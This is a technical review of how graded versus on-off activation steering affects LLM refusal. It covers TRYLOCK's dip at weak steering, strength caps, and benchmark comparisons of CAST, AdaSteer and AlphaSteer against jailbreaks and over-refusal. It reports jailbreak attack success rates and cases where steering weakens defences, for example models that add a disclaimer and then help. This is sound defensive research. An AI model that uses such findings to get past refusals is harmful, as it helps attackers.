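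Averaging can produce a smooth curve from abrupt changes. Take five invented harmful prompts with required strengths of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and a model that always takes the likelier option:

| Strength applied to all | A (needs 1) | B (needs 3) | C (needs 5) | D (needs 7) | E (needs 9) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | answers | answers | answers | answers | answers | 0% |
| 2 | refuses | answers | answers | answers | answers | 20% |
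| 4 | refuses | refuses | answers | answers | answers | 40% |
| 6 | refuses | refuses | refuses | answers | answers | 60% |
| 8 | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | answers | 80% |
| 10 | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | 100% |

The refusal rate rises in a straight line even though each prompt switches from compliance to refusal at a single strength. With hundreds of prompts whose required strengths cluster around a middle value, the line would become an S-curve. A smooth average therefore doesn't show that half the strength produces a partial refusal, because half the strength may just be enough for some of the prompts.

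That can still make a ramp worthwhile, if the score tracks the required strength:

| Rule | Strengths for A to E | Prompts refused | Average strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Switch at 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Ramp, score rises with required strength | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Ramp, score falls with required strength | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 3 | 6 |

With a good score, the ramp produces as many refusals as the stronger switch while using 40% less strength. It does no better than the weaker switch if the score leads to weaker steering on the prompts that need stronger steering. This can happen with a harmfulness probe, as in the earlier example of a disguised request.

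The reduction in steering strength matters little for prompts A to E, because the model still refuses a harmful prompt that gets more steering than it needs, as long as the text stays coherent. It matters more for harmless prompts that the score wrongly flags. If such a prompt has a required strength of 7 and the ramp gives it 4, the model still answers, whereas the switch at 10 makes it refuse.

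Stronger steering also damages the text more. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that, at small strengths, the loss in their model's ability to predict text grows with the square of the strength. If this held up to a strength of 10, the average damage from the good ramp would be 44% of that from the switch at 10.

### A dip in TRYLOCK

Thornton (2026), in *TRYLOCK*, reports a case in which more steering made prompts less likely to be refused, contrary to the assumption made so far. TRYLOCK is a defence for Mistral-7B that combines steering with further training. Thornton first tuned the model by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one, here a refusal over a harmful answer.

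Thornton then steered the tuned model in eight layers. The steering vector was the average difference between activations for 100 attack prompts with and without an instruction to refuse the request. The test set had 249 attack prompts and 50 harmless prompts that resemble attacks:

| Steering strength | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.8% | 44% |
| 1.0 | 59.4% | 26% |
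| 2.0 | 8.0% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 0.0% | 98% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 100% |

At strength 1.0, about 148 attacks succeeded, compared with 99 without steering, a difference too large to be chance. The original Mistral model had an attack success rate of 46.5%, so weak steering made the tuned model more vulnerable than the original. The model also refused fewer harmless prompts, which suggests that it became more willing to answer in general.

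Thornton offers three hypotheses:

- The push is too weak to carry the activation to refusal but strong enough to make the model's decision unstable.
- The push disrupts the refusal behaviour learned in preference tuning without putting anything in its place.
- Tuning and steering compete, and below a critical strength of about 1.5 they interfere with each other instead of adding up.

These explanations overlap considerably, and the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. Thornton measured how much the vector contributed at different depths. At strength 1.0, it contributed unusually little in the middle layers (0.08, compared with 0.18 at strength 0.5) and unusually much in the late ones (0.89, compared with 0.68 at strength 1.5). This fits interference between layers but doesn't show what causes the interference.

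If steering the original, untuned Mistral at strength 1.0 also raised attack success, the tuning could not be the explanation. Thornton reports results for that model only at strength 2.0, which lowered attack success to 22.5%. The evidence for the dip is therefore one author's sweep of one model with one vector, and the dip may be a side effect of combining steering with preference tuning.

Refusal may not respond gradually to steering strength. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steers five traits of an AI agent. For one of them, eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made performance worse, while high strengths produced a new and stable pattern of behaviour. Vectors can also weaken refusal by accident. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors for various behaviours changed how often jailbreaks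 worked, and that increases of more than 30 points were common for some of them.

### Three levels instead of a ramp

If refusal dips at intermediate steering strengths, a ramp will assign those strengths to prompts with intermediate scores. Suppose a developer used the ramp $\lambda = 2.5p$ on Thornton's model, where $p$ is the probability of harm. Prompts with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.6 would get strengths from 0.5 to 1.5, the range that Thornton advises against. A prompt with a probability of 0.4 would get a strength of 1.0, at which the most attacks succeeded. The ramp would weaken the model's defence on the borderline prompts it is supposed to handle more carefully.

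Any rule that raises strength continuously from below the dip to above it must assign each strength in between to some score. A steep S-curve reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. With a maximum strength of 2.5 and the S-curve from the earlier examples, probabilities from about 0.36 to 0.54 would still produce strengths in that range.

TRYLOCK avoids the dip by using three fixed strengths. A separate 3-billion-parameter language model reads the prompt and labels it safe, suspicious or an attack, which sets the strength to 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 respectively. An ordinary on-off switch would also skip the dip, as would a rule that jumps from 0 to 1.5 and rises gradually from there. The dip is therefore a reason to include a jump, but not a reason to use three levels specifically or to avoid graded strength above the jump.

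Using the three strength levels instead of a fixed strength of 2.0 lowered refusals of harmless prompts from 60% to 48%, a difference of six prompts out of 50, while attack success stayed at 8.0%. The 48% refusal rate is still well above the original model's 34%. On JailbreakBench, a public test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, refusals of harmless requests fell from 54% to 46%, and attack success stayed at 11.0%. Adding a step that decodes disguised text before the model reads it lowered attack success to 5.6%.

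The results by label show how the levels worked:

| Label | Strength | Attacks with this label | Of these, successful | Harmless prompts with this label | Of these, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 45 | 17.8% | 18 | 22.2% |
| Suspicious | 1.5 | 52 | 5.8% | 22 | 54.5% |
| Attack | 2.5 | 152 | 5.3% | 10 | 80.0% |

The classifier performed poorly. It labelled only 18 of the 50 harmless prompts as safe, and it also labelled 45 attacks as safe. Most of those 45 attacks still failed, presumably because the tuned model would have refused many of them anyway.

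The figures are inconsistent, however. At a fixed strength of 2.5, the model answered one of 50 harmless prompts, but with the classifier it answered two of the ten steered at 2.5. No attack succeeded at a fixed 2.5, but with the classifier about eight of the 152 attacks steered at that strength did. The model generated its replies without randomness, so the same prompt at the same strength should have had the same result. Thornton also lists 24 successful attacks against the three-level version, which is 9.6% of 249, not 8.0%. The claim that attack success was exactly unchanged is therefore doubtful, although all the counts are consistent with a large reduction from 46.5%.

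The edges of the dip are also uncertain, because Thornton's sweep has no results for 0.5 or 1.5, the two levels chosen to fall on either side of it. The only figures for those strengths are from prompts that the classifier selected, so they aren't directly comparable with the sweep. Thornton also didn't test a two-level switch with the same classifier. Doing so would show whether the middle level is useful.

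### Steady increases along many directions

Joad and colleagues found no comparable dip when they steered along their 11 refusal directions. Some of their directions came from prompts about crime or hate speech. Others came from requests that a model should decline for different reasons, such as incomplete questions or questions that treat it as a person. For Llama-3.1-8B, they tested small strengths in steps of 0.25. Each cell below gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless ones:

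| Source of the direction | Strength 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety refusals | 44 / 26% | 49 / 29% | 58 / 31% | 99 / 100% |
| Requests for help with crime | 44 / 26% | 46 / 30% | 60 / 31% | 100 / 100% |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 44 / 26% | 45 / 25% | 55 / 31% | 88 / 85% |
| Incomplete requests | 44 / 26% | 44 / 25% | 46 / 30% | 65 / 70% |

Refusals of harmful prompts never fell below the unsteered rate at any of these strengths, on any of the 11 directions. (As with Gemma, the unsteered rates don't match the 50% that the paper states.)

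Intermediate steering strengths are useful. Along the ordinary safety direction, raising the strength from 0 to 1.0 added 14 points to refusals of harmful prompts and only 5 to refusals of harmless ones. Raising it from 1.0 to 2.5 added 41 points for harmful prompts and 69 for harmless ones. Moderate steering seems to affect harmful prompts that were already close to refusal, while strong steering affects all prompts. These results support choosing a moderate strength, but they don't favor graded strength over an on-off switch, because a switch can apply a moderate strength just as easily.

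How quickly refusals increase with strength depends on the steering direction. On Gemma-2-9B, steering at strength 30 made the model refuse 38% of harmless prompts with the incomplete-request direction, but 82% with a direction derived from requests for professional advice. It refused more than 90% of harmful prompts in both cases. A ramp fitted to one refusal vector could therefore be far too steep or too shallow for another, even on the same model. The Gemma sweep starts at strength 10, so it would not show a dip at lower strengths.

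Other work supports the same conclusion. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise accept, with the largest effects in Llama models. Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer's defence success improved gradually as they raised its global strength, while activations for harmless prompts hardly changed.

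A steady increase is thus the more common result, and Thornton's dip may be specific to that model and its tuning. But developers can't assume that a new model has no dip. Checking only requires including several small strengths in the sweep, on the model they plan to deploy.

### Why strengths need an upper limit

Problems are more common at the other end of the range. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) steered reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their method uses one direction for each of 20 safety principles, such as preventing physical harm or protecting privacy. Each direction points from the average activation for unsafe replies to the average for safe ones. If the prompt's activation is closer to the unsafe average than to the safe one, the method adds that direction at a fixed strength.

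One study tested steering strengths from 0.5 to 2.5 on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 20 prompts in each condition. Strengths below 2.0 had little or no effect. At 2.0, the share of unsafe outputs fell from 60% to 15% on the smaller model and from 80% to 40% on the larger one. At 2.5, part of the improvement disappeared.

So few prompts can't locate the best strength precisely, but both models did best at the same strength. Li and colleagues scale the strength to the activation's length, so at 2.0 each principle that applies adds a push twice as long as the activation. The total push can therefore vary between prompts even though the strength is fixed. When they applied all 20 directions to every prompt, the smaller model's unsafe share fell by only 5 points instead of 45, which may be another sign of too much steering.

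These results measure the share of unsafe outputs, which can fall without refusals rising. In one variant, Li and colleagues repeated the push over the first eight generated tokens. On the larger model, this lowered the unsafe share by 65 percentage points, but the replies were often repetitive or off-topic. The judge could rate such replies as safe because they contained no usable harmful content.

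Raising the steering strength can also reduce refusals. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, refusals peaked at 90 to 95% on the larger Qwen3 model and 40 to 77% on the smaller one, then fell at high strengths. Joad and colleagues also steered Llama along directions built from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many simpler parts. They describe the rise in refusals as steady, but in several of their results refusals fall at the top of the strength range. For the direction from incomplete requests, raising the strength from 1.0 to 1.2 lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 97% to 77%. The model still refused 95% of harmless prompts, so it was not simply returning to its normal behaviour.

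Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain that a very long steering vector leaves little of the original activation, because transformers rescale activations before using them. Suppose a model rescales every activation to length 1, and two prompts produce the activations (3, −1) and (4, 2). Without steering, these become (0.95, −0.32) and (0.89, 0.45), which are easy to tell apart. After steering with strength 100 along (0.6, 0.8), they become (0.62, 0.78) and (0.62, 0.79). The activations are now almost identical, so the model's output depends almost entirely on the vector. If the vector makes a few words or punctuation marks more likely, the model may repeat those instead of writing a refusal.

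A ramp calculates a new strength for each prompt, and an unusual prompt can score far outside the range used to fit the line. AdaSteer therefore clips its strengths, and any ramp without a built-in maximum should do the same.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest setting the strength in two steps. The developer first finds the largest strength at which the model still writes normally, then looks below it for the strength that best produces the desired behaviour within an acceptable loss of quality. For a ramp, the first step gives the cap. A lower limit can keep the strength above a dip, but without a gate, every harmless prompt then gets at least that much steering.

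A cap also means that steering can't stop some attacks. If text becomes incoherent above strength 8 in the five-prompt example, neither rule can make the model refuse prompt E coherently, because E needs 9. The switch would have to use 8 instead of 10, so the model would refuse A to D with either the switch or the good ramp. The ramp's remaining advantage would be weaker steering on A, B and C.

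## How graded and on-off steering compare on borderline prompts

Several papers compare graded schemes with CAST's on-off gate and usually find that the graded schemes perform better. But the schemes also use different scores, vectors and tuning, so these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from grading the strength. No published experiment on refusal seems to have isolated that effect.

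### Small changes to confirmed failures

The closest look at borderline prompts comes from PatchBench-Local, a test in *PatchBench* that starts from harmful requests the model really did answer. The team ran 15,314 harmful prompts through eight open models, ranked the harmful answers by severity, and picked 50 clear failures per model by hand. A language model then wrote 29 neighbours of each prompt:

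- 19 harmful neighbours, which keep the request but change its form (ten paraphrases, two translations and seven changes to punctuation, capitals or spelling)
- 5 harmless neighbours with the same structure, including any multiple-choice options
- 5 harmless neighbours that reuse the dangerous words

For example, if the original asked how to silence a pistol with household materials, a neighbour with the same structure might ask how to quieten a squeaky hinge with household materials, and one with the same words might ask who invented the pistol.

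Harmful correction is the share of original prompts and harmful neighbours that the steered model refuses. Harmless preservation is the share of harmless neighbours that it doesn't refuse. WildGuard, a safety classifier, labels which replies are refusals, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of 202 replies.

The team tuned the methods on separate validation prompts of the same kinds, giving equal weight to refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Each cell below shows correction, then preservation. The averages exclude Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model (109 billion parameters) that the team added as a check.

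| Model | Unsteered | Constant | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
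| Average of these four | 30.4 / 98.4 | 90.2 / 51.5 | 72.5 / 80.3 | 85.3 / 83.1 | 79.8 / 89.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 79.7 / 74.8 |

Constant steering corrects the most on average, but it also makes the model refuse nearly half of the harmless neighbours. AlphaSteer beats CAST on both correction and preservation on all four smaller models, and AdaSteer does so on three. Some of these leads are too small to trust. Each preservation score comes from 500 prompts in 50 related groups, so AdaSteer's two-point preservation lead on Qwen could easily be chance. Its lead on Gemma, ten points on preservation and 29 on correction, is far too large to be chance.

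CAST preserves more harmless neighbours than AdaSteer on Llama-3.1-8B, and more than either graded scheme on Llama-4-Scout. Neither exception is strong evidence for the on-off gate. On Llama-3.1-8B, the result reversed when GPT-4o wrote the neighbours instead of Mistral Large, with CAST preserving 60.6% and AdaSteer 70.4%. On Llama-4-Scout, constant steering already preserves 94.5% of harmless neighbours, so the gate had little room to improve preservation, and it lowered correction from 62.5% to 44.6%.

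The change of writer affected CAST more than the others. Its average preservation fell from 80.3% to 73.9%, while AdaSteer's rose by two points and AlphaSteer's hardly changed. CAST's sensitivity could be due to many prompts scoring close to its threshold, or to a poor condition vector.

CAST preserves general knowledge clearly better on average, losing 1.3 points of MMLU accuracy, compared with 6.0 for AdaSteer, 7.0 for AlphaSteer and 16.5 for constant steering. Qwen is an exception, with AdaSteer losing 2.5 points and CAST 3.4. A developer who checked only MMLU accuracy or only the preservation of harmless neighbours could easily pick the wrong scheme. On Mistral, the two graded schemes preserve about 96% of harmless neighbours but lose 10 to 12 points on MMLU. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST loses 0.07 points on MMLU but 26 points of preservation.

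The MMLU results are consistent with how the schemes work. CAST's gate should stay closed on most exam questions, leaving the model unsteered. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer have no gate, and even weak steering on every question can add up to a measurable loss of accuracy.

### Shared words and shared structure

The two kinds of harmless neighbour show whether a model refuses one because it contains a word like "pistol" or because it has the structure of an earlier attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer causes few word-based refusals but many structure-based ones, while AdaSteer causes a substantial number of word-based refusals. CAST's mistaken refusals are mainly structure-based on Llama-3.1-8B and mainly word-based on Gemma, and it causes few of either kind on Mistral.

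AlphaSteer's geometry may explain its pattern. Its steering vanishes only on prompts that resemble its harmless collection, which here combined everyday Alpaca instructions with CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should decline. If few of those prompts were multiple-choice questions, the format alone could move an activation outside the region where the steering vanishes. AlphaSteer also lost about 10 points on MMLU, another multiple-choice test, on two models. But it lost only 2.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the many structural refusals, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

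The split is useful to a developer because the two kinds of refusal need different remedies. Harmless prompts with alarming words, such as those in OKTest, would help with refusals based on words but probably do little for those based on structure. To reduce refusals based on structure, the training data would need harmless requests in the formats attackers use.

### How often CAST's gate opened

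CAST and constant steering use the same refusal vector and strength in this test, so their scores give an estimate of how often the gate opened. On Llama-3.1-8B, constant steering raises refusals of harmful prompts by 57.2 points and CAST raises them by 50.3, which is 88% as much. If flagged prompts respond to steering like the rest, the gate opened on about 88% of the harmful prompts. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

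| Estimated share flagged | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 76% | 61% | 88% | 58% |
| Harmless neighbours | 51% | 22% | 53% | 31% |

These figures are rough, partly because CAST can steer only the layers after its check, so it may steer fewer layers than constant steering does. Still, they are much worse than in CAST's original tests, where the same calculation gives at most 7% for harmless prompts, which were everyday instructions rather than borderline ones.

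So CAST's main weakness here is detection. A ramp based on the same score would have the same problem, steering weakly on many harmful prompts and strongly on many harmless ones. The training data may be partly responsible. CAST's condition vector comes from contrasting harmful prompts with Alpaca instructions, few of which resemble harmful prompts. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer also used the CoCoNot prompts.

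### AdaSteer against CAST on jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues compared AdaSteer with CAST on their seven kinds of jailbreak, and also with InferAligner, the other on-off gate described earlier. Each cell gives the average defence success rate, then the average compliance on XSTest and OKTest:

| Scheme | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 44.6 / 94.4 | 41.4 / 95.0 | 30.3 / 86.3 |
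| CAST | 63.4 / 95.0 | 42.0 / 95.6 | 34.1 / 82.0 |
| InferAligner | 71.9 / 80.5 | 65.9 / 93.4 | 70.7 / 74.5 |
| AdaSteer | 91.9 / 97.9 | 91.7 / 91.1 | 85.9 / 92.8 |

CAST barely improves on the unsteered Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2. Zhao and colleagues say this is because CAST distinguishes only plain harmful prompts from harmless ones, and jailbreaks resemble the harmless ones. If they are right, much of AdaSteer's lead comes from recognising attacks that CAST misses, since neither a fixed nor a graded strength can help when steering isn't switched on.

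Missed detection can't explain all of CAST's results. On Qwen2.5, CAST lowered refusals of AIM from 92% to 80% and refusals of GCG from 88% to 68%. The models generated replies without randomness, so those refusals should have stayed the same if the gate had stayed closed. The gate apparently opened on some of these prompts, and steering turned refusals into answers or into text that no longer counted as a refusal. On Llama-3.1, CAST's win rate on AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions was only 37.7%. Replies identical to the unsteered model's would score 50%, so the gate must have opened on many harmless requests, and this version of CAST was probably not a very good on-off switch.

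InferAligner's results support that suspicion. It is also a switch, but its defence success is 8 to 37 points higher than CAST's. It also causes more over-refusal on all three models. AdaSteer, which is graded, has a defence success 15 to 26 points higher than InferAligner's. The gap between two switches can therefore be as large as the gap between InferAligner and a graded scheme.

AdaSteer also has a second term that steers the model toward answering harmless-looking prompts, which neither gate can do. Without that term, AdaSteer's compliance on XSTest and OKTest is 21 points below CAST's on Llama-3.1 and 16 points below on Qwen2.5, but 8 points above on Gemma-2. It still stops far more attacks than CAST on all three models. AdaSteer's good results on borderline prompts therefore depend heavily on a signed strength and a second score, both of which a switch could also have.

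### Comparisons on toxicity

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared DSAS with CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer under the limits on lost ability described earlier. The table shows the share of toxic completions. The CAA results allow the most direct comparison with CAST because both methods add a vector.

| Scheme | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
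| CAA at constant strength | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

CAA with DSAS does best on all three models. CAST comes within 1.3 points of it on Qwen2.5-7B and does better there than DSAS combined with either of the other two steering methods. CAST does badly on Gemma, where even constant steering leaves much less toxicity. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute this to CAST's gate, which seldom opened, so raising the steering strength made little difference.

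The gate was poor on the other models too, where the best conditions the search found had F1 scores of only 70 to 73%. If half of the examples are toxic, a rule that flags every text has an F1 of 2/(2 + 1) = 67%, so these gates were only slightly better than no gate. CAST also decides whether to steer only once, from the prompt, whereas DSAS can react to an insult halfway through the reply. The poor gates and the single decision both favour DSAS, and neither is a difference between on-off and graded steering. In another team's comparison, mentioned earlier, CAST did better than DSAS on one of two newer models.

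### Why over-refusal and jailbreaks belong in the same test

Most of the harmful neighbours in PatchBench-Local are paraphrases or small edits rather than new ways to disguise a harmful request, so a steering scheme could score well on it and still fail against an unfamiliar jailbreak, especially if the scheme sometimes steers toward compliance, as AdaSteer does.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, measured that risk. They took five methods for reducing over-refusal, including a difference in means and a linear probe's weights, and applied them to four models. The training data included harmful requests paired with refusals, so the steering was supposed to leave justified refusals alone. They then tested 100 harmful requests, first as written and then behind 25 different jailbreak texts. These are the results before and after steering along a difference in means:

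| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe replies, plain harmful requests | Safe replies, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 → 58% | 97 → 93% | 55 → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52 → 86% | 88 → 86% | 60 → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 → 95% | 95 → 87% | 92 → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35 → 54% | 92 → 96% | 60 → 44% |

The last column shows a serious loss of protection. A test with only the first two columns would miss this loss and make the trade look good. Safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of the five methods and four models. One method removes the part of the steering vector that lies along true refusal, but safety still fell by 9 to 25 points with it.

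Goyal and Daumé looked for the reason in Qwen2.5's activations and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak attached lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A push that makes harmless-looking prompts easier to answer therefore also helps disguised attacks. Their methods steer every prompt, so the size of the loss may not carry over to AdaSteer, which sets its compliance push from a score. But the same problem arises whenever an attack gets a harmless-looking score. The mistake then does more harm than it would with an on-off gate, because the compliance push weakens the model's own defences, which a closed gate would leave unchanged.

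### What else differs between the schemes

Even in *PatchBench*, which gives the schemes the same validation procedure, a great deal varies besides the shape of the rule:

| | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | similarity to a condition vector | positions along two directions | linear score inside a matrix |
| Source of the refusal vector | refusing and complying openings | refused and answered harmful prompts | same as AdaSteer |
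| Layers steered | middle half, after the check | from the middle on, with the compliance push in the last quarter | middle half |
| Choice of strength | reused from constant steering | two fitted lines with limits | its own search |
| Can push away from refusal | no | yes | yes, if the score is negative |

The reused strength probably puts CAST at a disadvantage. The team chose it for constant steering, where a higher strength would have damaged the reply to every harmless prompt. A gate leaves many of those prompts unsteered, so the best strength for gated steering could well be higher. On Llama-4-Scout, constant steering at the chosen strength corrected only 62.5% of harmful prompts, and a gate that only withholds some of that steering is unlikely to do better.

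Tuning can also change a scheme's results from one paper to the next. *TERM* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that AlphaSteer's over-refusal rate on XSTest is 8.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, 4.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and 20.8% on Gemma-2-9B. In the tests in *LLM-VA* (2026), which also proposes a rival method, AlphaSteer on Gemma-2-9B refuses 28.7% of the harmless XSTest prompts and 88.9% of those from OR-Bench. Gemma-2-9B already refuses most OR-Bench prompts without steering, so AlphaSteer isn't responsible for all of the 88.9%. On one 7-billion-parameter model in the same tests, AlphaSteer refuses only 5.0% and 7.7%, but it lets through 45.4% of plain harmful requests. These gaps are larger than most differences between schemes in *PatchBench*.

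Measured protection also depends on reply length. Bosco and Srinivasan tested their gate on replies of 64 tokens. When they let the model write 256, attack success with the gate in place rose from 5.0% to 17.5% for prefix injection and from 30.0% to 55.0% for persona role-play, because the model began with a disclaimer and then went on to help. Refusals of harmless prompts did not change. At 256 tokens, they found no steering strength that both stopped the attacks and kept the text coherent. A comparison based on the first few sentences of each reply could therefore overstate the protection from any steering scheme.

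### The nearest tests of a step against a ramp

The cleanest test so far is not about refusal. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) makes text diffusion models safer. These models write by refining a whole passage over many steps instead of adding one token at a time. For each position in the text, the method computes a score $s$, which is positive if the activation lies on the harmful side of the midpoint between the harmful and safe averages. An on-off gate then applies safety guidance wherever the score is positive. In one ablation, a softer gate replaces it:

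$$a = \max\left(0,\ \frac{2}{1+e^{-s/\tau}} - 1\right)$$

At a position with a score of 50, the on-off gate applies full guidance, while graded steering applies 68% of it with $\tau = 30$ and 24% with $\tau = 100$. The comparison uses the same score and guidance for both methods and covers a range of guidance strengths.

The softness of the gate had no consistent effect. All four gates gave practically the same results on one model, while the on-off gate tended to produce fewer unsafe continuations on the other. This is mild evidence against ramps, but it comes from continuing toxic text, a task where a model doesn't face a single choice between answering and refusing. The evidence is also limited because the softer gates are still zero below the threshold, so they changed nothing for borderline text that scored slightly on the safe side.

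*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) includes an ablation that replaces the adaptive steering strength with a fixed one. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered average accuracy on reasoning and mathematics questions from 83.96% to 83.04%. The benefit of adapting the strength was small, and the task had no harmful prompts. The fixed version also had no gate.

Neither test establishes whether graded or on-off steering works better for refusal. AdaSteer, DSAS, MoRAS and MARS all lack an ablation comparing the two, and Thornton's three-level defence has no two-level version for comparison.

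### An experiment that changes only the ramp

A direct test would use one model, one harmfulness probe and one refusal vector, applied at the same layers and tokens throughout. It would leave out AdaSteer's second term or give every rule the same one. The only thing to vary would be the rule that turns the score into a strength. *Dr. No* already uses a suitable family, a sigmoid with a threshold $\theta$ and a temperature $T$:

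$$\lambda(p) = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-(p-\theta)/T}}$$

A low temperature makes this nearly a step, and a high one makes it a gentle ramp. With a maximum strength of 10 and a threshold of 0.5, it gives:

| Probability of harm | $T = 0.01$ | $T = 0.1$ | $T = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.55 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

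A fair comparison would match the rules on how often the model refuses harmful prompts. At the same maximum strength, the gentlest ramp steers plainly harmful prompts less than the switch does, so it might cause fewer wrong refusals only because it is a weaker defence. The experimenter should therefore search over $\theta$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ separately for each temperature, trying the same number of settings each time. From the settings at which the model refuses, say, 90% of harmful validation prompts, the experimenter would then test the one with the fewest refusals of harmless prompts. This also lets the switch run at its own best strength, which CAST did not do in *PatchBench*.

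*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows how much the choice of threshold can distort a comparison between steering methods whose downsides aren't matched. On a Llama model, its probe gate kept 65% of the benefit of steering every question, with 33% of the downside. A looser threshold kept 91% of the benefit, with 63% of the downside. The paper also compares the gate with ungated steering, weakened until its downside equals the gate's. The new experiment could include constant steering matched in the same way, to check that the probe score is useful at all.

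A minimum standard for the probe would guard against another comparison that ends up testing bad detection. *REACT* (2026), which steers models partway through their reasoning, sets its thresholds to catch as many harmful cases as possible with at most 5% false alarms. It then disqualifies any gate that catches fewer than 60% of harmful cases. By the estimates above, CAST's gate in *PatchBench* would exceed the 5% false-alarm limit on all four models.

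The test prompts should include harmless borderline prompts, plain harmful requests, and types of jailbreak not used in tuning. Given Bosco and Srinivasan's results, replies should be at least 256 tokens long, and judges should check them for harmful content and coherence as well as refusal.

The comparison would take a modest amount of compute. The earlier shortcut for testing thresholds, choosing between saved steered and unsteered replies, reproduced at least 99.7% of the gated replies in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. It also works for ramps if the scheme reads its score once, before steering, and the model generates without randomness. An experimenter could run each prompt at 21 strengths, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5, and save the replies. They could then test any rule by looking up each prompt's reply at the strength nearest to the one the rule sets. For 2,000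 prompts, 42,000 replies would be enough to evaluate every step and ramp in the family. The same replies would also show each prompt's required strength and any dip like the one Thornton found.

Refusal rates should be reported by score band, for example in steps of 0.1 in probability, because an overall average would hide most of the difference. If a tenth of the harmless prompts scored near the threshold and the ramp cut their refusal rate from 40% to 20%, the average over all harmless prompts would fall by only two percentage points. Within each band, detecting a difference between refusal rates of 20% and 30% with 80% power takes about 290 prompts per rule if the rules are tested on different prompts, and usually fewer if they are tested on the same ones.

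If the ramp does better than the switch, the experimenter could find out why by shuffling the ramp's strengths among the prompts within each narrow band, separately for harmful and harmless prompts, and looking up the replies again. Wider bands would test larger differences in strength. If the shuffle hardly changed refusals, matching the exact strength to each prompt would matter little. The ramp's advantage would then come from using moderate strengths near the threshold, and a switch with one or two intermediate levels could probably match it.
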